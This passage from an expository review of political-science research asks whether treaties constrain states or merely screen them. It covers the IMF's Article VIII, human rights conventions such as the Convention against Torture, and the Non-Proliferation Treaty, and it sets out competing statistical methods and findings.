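The state restricts payments when y* is above zero. α is the starting tendency, x stands for the measured factors, and β gives their weights. ε contains all unmeasured influences on restrictions, and μ contains those on the decision to accept. Their correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. If ρ is zero, the unmeasured reasons for accepting are unrelated to restricting, and ordinary regression does not have this bias. If ρ is negative, governments with stronger unmeasured reasons to accept are also less inclined to restrict, so ordinary regression overstates how much the treaty reduces restrictions.

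The model can estimate ρ without observing motives because some acceptances are more surprising than others. If a state accepts Article VIII when its economy and politics suggest that it would not, it probably had strong hidden reasons. If such states also restrict payments less than their circumstances predict, ρ is negative. This inference depends on an assumption about how the hidden factors are distributed. It is more secure if the researcher has a variable that affects acceptance but does not separately affect restrictions.

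Von Stein estimated ρ at −0.53 for states that had accepted, which is strong evidence of screening if the model is right. For the others she estimated −0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. She thought the difference made sense because the Fund can discourage a government that still has restrictions from accepting, but cannot force a compliant one to accept. Article VIII therefore keeps out unsuitable states better than it draws in suitable ones.

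She then predicted how likely the average state outside the article was to restrict payments if it stayed out and if it accepted. In the first year after a state freed its payments, acceptance lowered the probability by 13 percentage points. After that the effect almost disappeared. She calculated that hidden selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect estimated with the standard method, depending on the year.

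In Von Stein's view, the Fund's main contributions were helping to create the conditions for compliance and keeping unready governments from accepting. Acceptance could still reassure investors, because a government that meant to cheat would find it too burdensome to qualify.

### The dispute over the model

Simmons and Hopkins agreed that states do not accept treaties at random, but argued that a treaty can constrain states as well as screen them. A government may accept because it expects to comply, then face an unforeseen crisis. Because it has staked its reputation on open payments, it should then try harder to avoid restrictions than a similar government that had promised nothing. This is a sound objection to concluding that a treaty had no effect just because the states that joined were willing to comply.

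Simmons and Hopkins's main technical objection was to a variable that von Stein had added to the acceptance equation. It equalled one in every year after a state had accepted and zero otherwise. She included it so that only the years up to acceptance would affect the estimates, because a state cannot withdraw afterwards. But any state with a one has accepted by definition, so the variable predicts acceptance perfectly in those years. The model assigned each of 1,232 observations a probability of acceptance above 0.999999. In that situation the method has no correct solution, and more data would not help. Simmons and Hopkins considered this alone enough reason to reject her estimates.

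They also complained that she had changed several features of the original analysis at once and attributed the whole difference to selection. To check this, they ran a sensitivity test that changed only how her model handled hidden selection. When they removed it by fixing both correlations in the model at zero, the estimated effect in the first year after a restriction was 0.137, or 13.7 points. When they let the correlations vary, it was 0.098. Accounting for selection therefore lowered the estimate by about four points.

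The results for the second year, where Simmons had found her largest effect, show how much the other choices mattered.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated fall in the probability of restricting, second year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's model, rerun | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with a different standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes | 22 points | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model, with time since the last restriction treated as von Stein treated it | 12.4 points | 8 to 17 |
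| Von Stein's model, hidden selection set to zero | 16.4 points | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Von Stein's model, hidden selection allowed | 12.9 points | −3.5 to 28.5 |

The estimate depends most on how researchers treat time. A state that restricted payments last year is likely to do so again, and researchers have to model how quickly that tendency fades. Simmons used a smooth curve, while von Stein made separate adjustments for the first two years. This choice alone could halve the estimate, although neither side's theory gives a strong reason to prefer one version.

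The test weakens both von Stein's claim that selection explains most of the gap and the original figure of 27 points. Simmons and Hopkins reply that even the smallest estimate is substantial. One year after its last restriction, a state that had not accepted the article had a 24% chance of reimposing restrictions, compared with 11% for a state that had.

### Matching similar states

Simmons and Hopkins then estimated the effect by matching, which pairs each state that accepted with a state that did not but was otherwise as similar as possible, and compares what the two did next. For example, if a country restricted payments in three of the four years before accepting, its match should have done the same and had similar income, growth and reserves.

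The researchers divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these, a state accepted the article in the fifth year, leaving four years before acceptance and one after, and another 1,634 periods were available for comparison. For each period they calculated a propensity score, the probability that a state with those characteristics would accept. The score averaged 0.43 for the states that accepted and only 0.02 for the others, so most of the possible comparisons were useless. They matched each acceptance only with a comparison period that had the same record of restrictions and a similar propensity score. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

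They also tried to measure political will, which von Stein had treated as unobservable. They reasoned that a government determined to open its economy would probably also let capital move freely and join the world trade system. The matched states were similar in both respects.

In the year of acceptance, accepting states were 17.7 points less likely than their partners to restrict payments (interval −0.7 to 35.6). The following year, the difference was 24.2 points (interval 3.9 to 43.1). The second result is close to Simmons's original figure and is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the interval is too wide to establish the size of the effect.

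The matched states were also unusual. In one of the matched datasets, the share restricting payments fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before acceptance, so most had not reformed early in the way von Stein described. Yet the Fund generally did not let a state accept while it still had restrictions. Many of these states must therefore have removed theirs at about the time they accepted, while the states they were matched with did not have to meet this requirement. Part of the measured effect may come from the entry requirement rather than the legal obligation.

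Another weakness of matching, which Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, is that it assumes no hidden differences remain between matched states. Membership of the trade system is a reasonable sign of political will, but two members can differ greatly in how much they want open payments.

### Later tests

If screening fully explained compliance, compliance should collapse when a government that believed in the commitment is replaced by one that does not. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, tested a version of this by matching states and looking at changes in the governing party. When power moved from right to left, Article VIII had a smaller but still significant effect on what governments did. A new left-wing government inherits a promise it might not have made, which is the closest any of these studies comes to observing a reluctant member. The comparison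 is loose, because a party can be less keen on open markets than its predecessor and still prefer to keep the rule.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) tried to settle the dispute more directly in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*. They doubted that matching could deal with hidden motives and illustrated the danger with a 1998 voting experiment in New Haven. One researcher used matching on its data and concluded that telephone calls raised turnout by five points. The original experimenters then applied his method to two groups that nobody had reached by telephone and found a difference of 5.6 points, although calls that never took place could not have affected turnout.

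Braumoeller and colleagues kept the idea of a selection model but relaxed its assumption about how the hidden factors are distributed. They tested their method on simulated data where they knew the right answer. Matching missed it by 41 to 145% on average, while their method missed by no more than 7%. Matching was bound to do badly because they had built a hidden factor into the data. The simulations therefore show that matching can fail seriously, but not that it failed for Article VIII.

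They tried 153 combinations of assumptions on the real data and kept the one that fitted best. Acceptance made the states that had accepted 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The effect was smaller than Simmons had reported but lasted longer, staying between 5 and 10 points for a decade. They estimated that acceptance would have lowered the probability of restrictions by 10.5 points in states that had not accepted. They interpreted the larger figure as evidence of screening, because the states that stayed out would have had to change more.

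Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that Simmons was right about constraining and von Stein about screening, but they agree with von Stein only in part. She had found that, among the states that accepted, hidden reasons for accepting were associated with fewer restrictions. They found the opposite association in that group, and the average correlation in their model was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. They base their case for screening instead on the gap between 5.9 and 10.5 points.

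The most reasonable reading of the dispute is that the commitment modestly constrains the states that accept it. This effect appears under most methods, but its size depends heavily on analytical choices that the data cannot settle. There is also good evidence of screening, chiefly from the Fund's own practice and the long-standing differences between states that accepted the commitment and states that never did.

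### What the case can say about pressure

None of these studies compares members that joined under pressure with members that joined willingly. The Fund mainly urged governments to accept the obligations if they had already freed their payments, and it offered them no direct reward. The estimates therefore describe members selected for their readiness to comply. Pressuring states to join would remove much of that selection, as in the earlier example of 200 states.

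Forcing a state to accept would probably also weaken the market enforcement that Simmons describes, because the state would risk less of its reputation by breaking a promise made under threat. The Fund's regular reviews would still expose new restrictions, whatever the state's reason for joining.

The 10.5-point figure for states that stayed out is a projection from how voluntary acceptance worked, so it may not predict how reluctant members would behave. It leaves out resentment at being forced to join and any penalty that the states applying the pressure might impose for cheating. Either could change the result considerably.

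The Fund had leverage over its borrowers because its stand-by loans, which a government draws in stages, barred further drawings if the government imposed or tightened restrictions on current payments. States that used Fund credit were still more likely to restrict payments, whether or not they had accepted Article VIII. But governments tend to borrow when they are short of foreign currency, which is also when restrictions are most tempting, so this does not show that the loan condition failed.

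The entry test may be the Fund practice that transfers best to reluctant states. Governments that press a state to join a treaty could require it to change its conduct before they admit it, instead of rewarding its signature. That would keep out governments unwilling to change, but not those that plan to reverse the change after joining. Even some members that the Fund had screened brought back restrictions about two years after acceptance.

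## Human rights treaties and strategic ratifiers

The IMF usually urged governments to accept Article VIII only once they were ready to comply, but nobody checks a government's readiness before it ratifies a human rights treaty. Many governments that torture prisoners or jail critics have joined. Simmons points to Burundi, Uzbekistan and Cambodia, which ratified all six of the main United Nations human rights treaties but showed little regard for their contents. These treaties therefore provide the largest body of evidence on strategic ratifiers, governments that join for benefits unrelated to what a treaty requires.

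Human rights treaties also lack the usual means of enforcement between states. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise their own tariffs, but a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in response to another government's abuses. A government that ratifies insincerely therefore risks little direct retaliation. Most of the research concerns the Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

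### Members with poor records

States sometimes join treaties they do not agree with. Hathaway reports in *The Cost of Commitment* (2003) that about 40% of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified the torture convention, roughly the same share as among countries with none. For the Genocide Convention, the corresponding figures were 47% and 50%. Afghanistan, Colombia and Mexico all ratified the torture convention in 1987 although they regularly practised torture. Belgium, Iceland and the United States had much better records but joined only in the second half of the 1990s.

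These figures come from her earlier study, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which used data on 166 countries over about forty years. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Treaty members generally had better ratings than non-members. But once Hathaway adjusted for other influences on a country's conduct, members quite often had worse ratings than expected without the treaty.

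Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that ratification did not reliably reduce it and was sometimes associated with more of it. They argued that governments used ratification as window dressing. They also found less repression in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations, which suggests that the wider human rights movement may help even where ratification does not.

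Powell and Staton (2009) report an especially poor record under the torture convention in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*. In an average year from 1987 to 2004, 83% of the states that had ratified without reservations committed at least one reported act of torture, and 42% committed fifty or more. Of the states that ratified, 81% violated the convention in the year they joined. Powell and Staton argue that governments should comply for at least a short time after joining if they ratify to lock in a policy or to prove their good intentions, as several theories hold.

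However, a single incident is a strict test, because the definition includes cruel treatment by police officers and prison guards. The states that failed it in their year of ratification include Australia, Belgium and Japan, whose governments may have been sincere but unable to control every police station. The 42% figure is better evidence of insincerity, though it also includes governments that wanted to stop torture and could not. Across all states in the data, members and non-members together, the corresponding rates were 83% and 43%, so before any adjustment members tortured about as often as states in general.

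The worse-than-expected ratings also do not show that the treaties caused harm. Growing unrest might lead a government both to ratify a treaty to calm its critics and to torture more people in the same year.

### Why a repressive government might join

Hathaway argues that the cost of joining depends on two things: how much a government would have to change in order to comply, and how likely it is that anyone will make it change. In simplified form,

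expected cost of joining = cost of complying × probability of having to comply.

Suppose the burden of complying is 100 for a dictatorship and 20 for a democracy. If the dictatorship has a 5% chance of having to comply and the democracy a 50% chance, the expected burden of joining is 5 for the dictatorship and 10 for the democracy. The dictatorship therefore has less reason to hesitate, despite its worse record. Hathaway found that this account fitted the pattern of ratification better than the usual assumptions that joining burdens all states about equally or burdens those furthest from compliance most.

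A dictator who expects a treaty to do him little harm may not object to it, but he still needs a reason to join. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland used domestic politics to explain why dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join the torture convention than those that do not. In his account, both the torture and the joining result from having several political parties. Where a dictator permits no opposition, few people dare to defy him, so he has less occasion to torture them. Where he permits some parties, more people defy him and are tortured, but the parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as joining the convention.

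James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff interpret the same pattern differently in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011). In their model, a dictator signs the convention and then deliberately violates it to show opponents how far he will go to keep power. The signal is believable because signing exposes him to prosecution if he loses office, so only a ruler determined to keep it would take the risk. They found that authoritarian governments that signed lasted longer in office and faced less opposition than those that did not.

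Vreeland's account and Hollyer and Rosendorff's both predict that torture will continue after ratification. Vreeland mainly tested who joins, so his results provide little evidence about whether the convention then changed anything. Hollyer and Rosendorff's argument depends on torture continuing, because the violation is what frightens the opposition. Their survival result could instead arise because dictators who already felt secure were more willing to sign. Their argument also needs evidence from opposition groups that they noticed the signature and drew the intended conclusion.

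Simmons tested a third motive, the expectation of being out of power before anyone enforces the treaty. Autocrats with that expectation should ratify late in their tenure. She found this pattern for four of the six main treaties in countries that had not been democratic at any time since the Second World War, but not in democracies. However, additional years in power made no difference to ratification of the torture convention, which most of these theories were meant to explain.

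### Courts and the decision to ratify

In all these accounts, a government joins insincerely because it expects to get away with it. Powell and Staton model how that expectation depends on the country's courts. In their model, a state faces an opponent who may attack it, and it decides whether to ratify the treaty and whether to repress the opponent. The state has resources worth 1. It loses S in international standing if it stays out of the treaty, r if it represses the opponent, and T if it leaves him free to attack and he does.

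If courts are weak, a victim of repression will not sue. The state can therefore ratify, avoid S and repress anyway, in which case it keeps 1 − r. If it ratifies and leaves the opponent alone, it keeps 1 − T. It will ratify and repress whenever T is greater than r.

The victim sues if the probability that the courts are effective, multiplied by what he could recover, exceeds the cost of going to court. When courts are strong enough to meet this condition, ratifying and repressing is the state's worst choice, because a judge may penalize it and exposure lowers its payoff by S. The state must then choose between joining and tolerating the opponent, for a payoff of 1 − T, and staying out and repressing him, for a payoff of 1 − r − S. It stays out only if T is greater than r + S.

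With r at 0.3, S at 0.2 and the threat T at 0.4, a state with weak courts joins and represses, because that gives it 0.7 rather than 0.6. A state with strong courts joins and complies, because that gives it 0.6 rather than 0.5. If T rises to 0.6, the state with strong courts prefers to stay out and repress.

S is in effect a penalty for refusing to join, so the model also predicts the effects of outside pressure. In the last example, raising S from 0.2 to 0.4 would make the state with strong courts join the treaty and comply. Where courts are weak, no increase in S changes how the government treats its opponents, because the government can avoid the whole penalty by ratifying. Verdier's nuclear model has the same implication for threats that apply only to states outside the treaty.

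To test the model, Powell and Staton estimated ratification and torture together for the years 1987 to 2000, using five measures of how well courts constrain the state. One is the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of as cash, which should be higher where they trust courts to enforce contracts. Between low and high values of this measure, the predicted probability of both ratifying and torturing systematically fell from 63% to 44%. With an expert rating of law and order, it fell from 68% to 49%. Seven of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide. For the banking measure, the fall could be from 9 to 47 points.

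Most of this reduction seems to come from less torture. Strong courts were associated with less torture on nearly every measure, but they clearly discouraged ratification only on the banking measure. There was little support for the prediction that states with strong courts would stay out of the convention in order to torture. Because the analysis did not compare the same courts with and without the convention, it cannot show whether judges were enforcing the treaty or only domestic law.

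The analysis also estimated ρ, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on ratification and those on torture. Von Stein used the same statistic in the IMF debate. The estimates ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, and none was distinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that hidden reasons for ratifying made states more or less likely to torture. However, two opposite tendencies could have cancelled out if the convention restrained some members while attracting others that tortured more.

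### Whether states are paid to ratify

Many scholars have assumed that governments ratify human rights treaties for aid, trade, investment or praise. If they did, these treaties would provide many cases of states rewarded for joining, and their poor record would be a reason for caution about offering such rewards. Nielsen and Simmons, in *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), tested whether governments actually received these rewards. They reasoned that if ratification regularly went unrewarded, governments would notice and stop expecting rewards.

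Nielsen and Simmons examined the civil rights covenant, the torture convention and an optional commitment attached to each. These commitments, the covenant's First Optional Protocol and the convention's Article 22, allow individuals to complain to an international committee, so accepting them might bring a larger reward. For each ratification, the researchers took data from the five years before it and looked for rewards in the year of ratification and the five years after it. They matched these episodes with similar periods in which a state had not ratified. For the torture convention, one such period was 1985 to 1995 in Bolivia, which joined in 1998. They also adjusted for how governments treated people, so that a reward for better conduct would not count as a reward for ratifying.

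| Commitment | Change in aid per person over six years (90% interval) | Chance of a trade agreement | Chance of an investment treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights covenant | +$1.25 (−0.23 to 2.74) | Up 2.5 points | Down 2.9 points |
| First Optional Protocol | +$1.13 (−0.28 to 2.54) | No clear change | Down 8.7 points |
| Torture convention | +$1.25 (−0.11 to 2.60) | No clear change | No clear change |
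| Article 22 | −$0.66 (−1.95 to 0.63) | Up 2.6 points | No clear change |

The estimates cover pairs of states in which the potential rewarder had already ratified the treaty. None of the changes in aid is distinguishable from zero, and only 16 of 448 alternative versions of the aid analysis supported a reward. The evidence for a reward is strongest for trade agreements, which two commitments made slightly more likely, but trade itself did not grow. Nielsen and Simmons could not explain the fall in investment treaties and doubted that it was a general effect.

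The aid results do not rule out a modest reward. Average aid in the data was $7.40 per person over six years, and the intervals for three of the four commitments include an increase of about a third of that amount. Nielsen and Simmons had chosen $2 as the smallest reward worth having, and they could rule out a reward of that size only for Article 22.

Interviews support their scepticism. Officials in Norway, a generous donor that has ratified more human rights treaties than any other country, said that they did not consider a recipient's treaty memberships when deciding on aid. A former head of the human rights department in Germany's foreign ministry said the same of German aid. He added that open pressure on other countries generally failed and served mostly to satisfy the German public. Donors also have little need to treat ratification as a sign of good conduct, since they can examine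 the conduct directly. When the United States Congress barred economic aid to severe violators in 1975, it commissioned reports on each country's practices.

Praise was just as scarce. In 34,335 press releases by the European Union from 1985 to 2010, Nielsen and Simmons found 16 that praised a state for ratifying or carrying out a human rights treaty. Without searching for criticism, they also came across 31 that criticized states for breaking one. They read all 151 State Department press briefings from 1991 to 2008 that mentioned a country within the two weeks around its ratification, and none praised the ratification. A briefing in March 2002 commended Mexico for its efforts against drug trafficking, but American officials said nothing when Mexico accepted the First Optional Protocol four days later. Ratifiers did not receive more official visits, and Amnesty International did not criticize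 them less.

### Rewards and threats the test could miss

The study is good evidence that wealthy states do not generally pay for ratification. It is less informative about threats to cut aid, because a government that ratifies to keep its existing aid will see no increase afterwards. The comparison with non-ratifiers should have shown whether donors regularly cut aid to states that refused, but it could not detect threats that worked, since donors never had to carry them out.

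The analysis could also miss rewards paid in advance. Because it adjusts for aid in the five years before ratification, early payments would raise the baseline and make the later change look smaller. Averaging over hundreds of ratifications could also hide a few real bargains. But Nielsen and Simmons looked separately at allies, former colonies, poorer countries and new democracies, where bargains seemed most likely, and found no consistent reward.

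Governments that depended on lenders or donors were slower to ratify some of these treaties, whereas pressure from lenders and donors would be expected to make them ratify sooner. In Simmons's analysis, governments using IMF credit ratified the civil rights covenant at less than half the rate of similar governments that were not, and the result for the covenant on economic and social rights was nearly the same. States that received more aid relative to their economies were slower to join the torture convention. Poorer countries ratified the civil rights covenant and the children's convention faster than richer ones, which could reflect pressure on weaker states but has many other possible explanations.

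Governments also face a milder pressure when they stand out for not ratifying. Simmons argues that activists and other governments have limited time to spend on holdouts, so a state faces much less pressure as one of fifty than as one of five. A government that cares little either way may join once its neighbours have, only to escape attention. This would explain why there is so little evidence that states are rewarded for ratifying. States were somewhat more likely to ratify three of the six treaties, including the torture convention, as more of their region did.

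At least one scheme explicitly rewards ratification. Under GSP+, the European Union removes most tariffs on goods from vulnerable developing countries that ratify and carry out 27 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good government. El Salvador ratified two conventions on trade union rights in 2006, after the EU had made them a condition. The reward can also give the EU leverage over compliance after a country has joined. In 2010 the EU suspended Sri Lanka's preferences because the country had failed to carry out three human rights treaties, including the torture convention. GSP+ is neither aid nor a negotiated trade agreement, so it falls outside two of the main tests in *Rewards for Ratification*.

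### Estimating preferences from the ratification record

In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu tried to account for states' hidden motives. He reasoned that a state's decisions on many other treaties reveal its general attitude toward treaties, and so how likely it was to join a particular one.

Lupu borrowed a method that political scientists use to estimate legislators' political positions from their votes. The method treats each vote as a choice between two positions and assumes that legislators usually choose the one closer to their own, so legislators who often vote together are placed close together. Lupu treated ratifying a treaty as a yes vote and staying out as a no vote, which gave every state a position based on its whole ratification record. He used these positions to estimate how likely each state was to join a human rights treaty, then matched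 members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

Suppose two states have joined almost the same treaties on refugees, the environment and trade, but only one has joined the convention on discrimination against women. Their shared record suggests similar preferences, so comparing how the two states later treat women gives better evidence of the convention's effect than comparing all members with all non-members.

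With this adjustment, Lupu found no significant effect for the civil rights covenant or the torture convention, but states that joined the women's convention did improve their respect for women's rights. This difference suggests that a treaty's effect depends on what it requires. A government can often improve women's legal rights without weakening its hold on power, whereas one that relies on torture or censorship has more to lose by giving them up. However, Lupu's method cannot show that this explains the difference.

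The method is limited as a test of strategic ratification because it measures how inclined a state is to join treaties, but not why. A government that joins every treaty to please foreign audiences will have nearly the same record as one that joins every treaty from conviction, so Lupu's map would place them side by side.

### Changing standards of reporting

Most of these findings rest on ratings that researchers derive from annual reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the reports had become stricter. Monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more kinds of conduct as abuse, so the same behaviour receives a worse rating in a later year.

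A hypothetical government tortures 100 people in 1985, and monitors discover 10 of them. It ratifies the torture convention, and by 2005 it tortures 50 people, of whom better-informed monitors discover 30. Reported torture has tripled even though actual torture has halved. Because the convention also gained members over these years, a researcher who pools the data may attribute the rise in reported torture to ratification rather than to better monitoring.

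Fariss built a statistical model that lets the standard behind the annual reports change from year to year. To keep scores comparable across years, he combined the reports with records of events such as genocides and mass killings, which researchers can revise as new evidence appears. The corrected scores show human rights improving over time. They also show that states that ratified the torture convention had better records, the reverse of the earlier result.

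David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged this in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), arguing that the model gives so much weight to mass killings that torture and political imprisonment hardly affect the trend. The same improvement appeared when they replaced the scores for these lesser abuses with random numbers, but disappeared when they allowed every kind of abuse to carry similar weight. This is a serious problem for any claim about torture, because a decline in genocide could make a government's record look better even if its police tortured people as much as before.

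Fariss's argument is still a good reason to distrust the finding that ratification makes conduct worse. It is weaker evidence that ratification improves conduct, because correcting the ratings does not remove the selection effect. His correction is also the same for every country in a given year, so if monitors examine members more closely than non-members, perhaps because members must report to treaty committees, some of the bias against members would remain.

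### Insincere commitments that citizens later used

A treaty's average effect may conceal large differences between countries. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons finds that ratification improves practices on average, most clearly in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She argues that this is because citizens do most of the enforcing. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of the rights a treaty promises, while those of stable autocracies can rarely organise or win in court. Citizens of the countries in between have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of success.

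On this account, a government's motive for ratifying matters less over time. Simmons cites Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink, who observed that repressive governments often make small concessions to their critics, such as ratifying a treaty, and almost always underestimate the consequences. These governments overrate their popularity and their control over events. Political conditions can also change unexpectedly, as they did at the end of the Cold War.

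Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, made the best-known miscalculation when his government ratified the torture convention in 1988. British police arrested him in London ten years later, and the convention became central to the legal case against him. One of his advisers on human rights said afterwards that it had never occurred to them that anyone would use it this way. Britain eventually sent him home on grounds of ill health. The convention bound him more than he intended, but only after he had lost power and travelled to a country with independent courts. Other rulers could learn from his mistake and avoid such travel.

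Heather Smith-Cannoy's *Insincere Commitments* (2012) asks why abusive governments accept procedures that let their own citizens complain to the United Nations. It examines Hungary, Slovakia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. She concludes that governments in economic trouble accept these procedures to quieten critics while they seek aid or better terms of trade. Nielsen and Simmons found no general increase in aid after such commitments, but a desperate government may still make them in the hope of receiving it.

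Smith-Cannoy concluded that even these commitments gave individuals, and the organisations that helped them, an otherwise unavailable way to challenge repression. The gain is modest because the committees that hear the complaints cannot force a government to act on their findings, and a ruler willing to ignore those findings can continue as before.

### How well the studies identify motive

Researchers inferred most of the motives in this literature from other facts. Vreeland observed which dictatorships allowed opposition parties, and Simmons used democracy, the ruling party's ideology and a country's main religion as signs of what its government wanted. Because these measures are independent of later compliance, using them to explain compliance isn't circular. But they describe the kind of government that ratified, and governments of the same kind can ratify for different reasons. Powell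 and Staton went further and assumed that every state ratified for the same reason, to avoid the consequences of staying out.

Continued torture is also poor evidence of an insincere motive, because it may reflect weak control over the police or a change of government. The studies support the claim that many repressive states ratify treaties and change their behaviour little. They don't show whether states that joined under pressure comply less than those that joined for praise, for domestic advantage or because their neighbours had. GSP+ is a better starting point, since the EU publishes its conditions and ratification dates are public. Researchers could compare how well states implemented the conventions they ratified to qualify and those they had already joined.

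## The Non-Proliferation Treaty in the statistics

States have more reason to enforce the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) than human rights treaties, because a government that secretly builds a nuclear weapon directly threatens its neighbours, while one that tortures its own citizens does not. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed other governments to join the NPT, so it is the closest thing to a large test of how reluctant members behave in a security agreement.

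### What members give up

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, but almost every other state did.

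A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other members and to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only state to have left.

Members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They declare their nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors check that none of the material goes into weapons. For two decades the inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. In 1991, after the war over Kuwait, investigators found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and an extensive programme that the inspections had missed. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington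 think tank CSIS, the IAEA then committed to looking for undeclared material as well. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Even so, the agency largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

Many members went without any inspections for years. A safeguards agreement should take effect within 18 months of joining, but only 55% of members had one in force in 1995, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*. By 2010 the figure was 87%. The United States let Saudi Arabia, a close partner, go about 20 years without an agreement. A state with little nuclear material could also sign a reduced agreement that gave the IAEA no means of checking whether the state qualified for it. The agency tightened these terms only in 2005. For much of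 the treaty's history, violations in many member states were therefore unlikely to be detected.

### Which states needed pressure

There are two popular explanations of why so many states gave up the option of a nuclear bomb. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain among states that would rather have few nuclear powers than enter an arms race with their neighbours. The other is that it is a cartel through which the existing nuclear powers stop other states from getting weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model in which most states comply willingly and the superpowers coerce the few that want weapons whatever the wider consequences.

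Coercion by the superpowers and voluntary compliance by other states depend on each other. Suppose that the superpowers lose 2 units by coercing one state and gain 30 from widespread non-proliferation. Coercion is then worthwhile for up to 15 states. If 60 states need coercing, the superpowers would lose 120 units and will not do it. The willing states would be less willing if they expected a rival to build a bomb unpunished. The superpowers also have to act together, because if only one of them disciplined its allies, the other could exploit the quarrel.

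On this account, the superpowers began to cooperate after France and China acquired weapons and became more troublesome allies. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that this was the main cause. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which gave both sides a reason to stabilise Europe. His objection does not address the claim that the superpowers coerced reluctant states.

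To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They report that the reactions fit their predictions, and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation. The data are well suited to showing that the superpowers colluded, but less suited to comparing members by motive, which would require following coerced and willing members after they joined and counting the violations in each group.

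Other evidence suggests that pressure explains only part of the treaty's membership. Kaplow's *Membership* (2022), a chapter of his book on the treaty, argues that American pressure poorly explains how membership changed over time. States were more likely to join when the treaty appeared to be working, as judged by its membership, inspections, enforcement and history of cooperation. This fits what governments said before the treaty existed. In 1962 the United Nations Secretary-General asked states under what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would only if their neighbours did too.

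Many members therefore joined without being coerced, but wanted the treaty only if others would keep it. If a superpower forced a dangerous state to join, that state's neighbours could then become willing members without being pressured themselves.

### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

Nicholas Miller studied the effect of pressure in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Economic sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes already under way. Miller argued that this record is misleading, because the states most vulnerable to sanctions anticipate them and never start a programme.

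Suppose 20 states want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend heavily on American trade, aid or protection. A credible threat of sanctions deters all 15. The other five start programmes, and the United States imposes sanctions on all five but stops only one. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds that they failed in four cases out of five, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 states.

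Miller argues that the American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law. He tested this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after the change. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, two dependent allies that had started programmes before the change.

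The sanctions Miller describes should do more for compliance than the penalty for staying out in Verdier's model, because they punish the pursuit of weapons and so still threaten a state after it has joined. But they need a sponsor willing to impose them, and the United States has sometimes had other priorities. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's programme but would set the objection aside for now.

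The effects of dependence and protection are also hard to separate. An ally that relies on American troops may refrain from building a bomb because it fears losing them, or because it feels safe enough without the bomb. In Kaplow's data on treaty members from 1968 to 2010, states with a defence pact with a nuclear power were more likely to seek weapons than similar states without such a pact. This shows that dependence on a nuclear ally did not guarantee restraint, but it does not refute Miller. The South Korean and Taiwanese programmes of the 1970s began before the threat he describes became law, and states with powerful protectors often have dangerous enemies.

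### Comparing members with similar non-members

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) gives the most careful estimate of the treaty's effect. It uses data from 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. It faces the same selection problem as the research on the IMF's Article VIII, because states that never wanted a bomb were more likely to join the treaty.

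Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, drawing on Lupu's method of inferring preferences from treaty records. They then matched each year of a member's record with a year from a non-member that had been about as likely to ratify and was similar in other measured respects. They ran a regression on the matched cases to see which states sought or acquired nuclear weapons.

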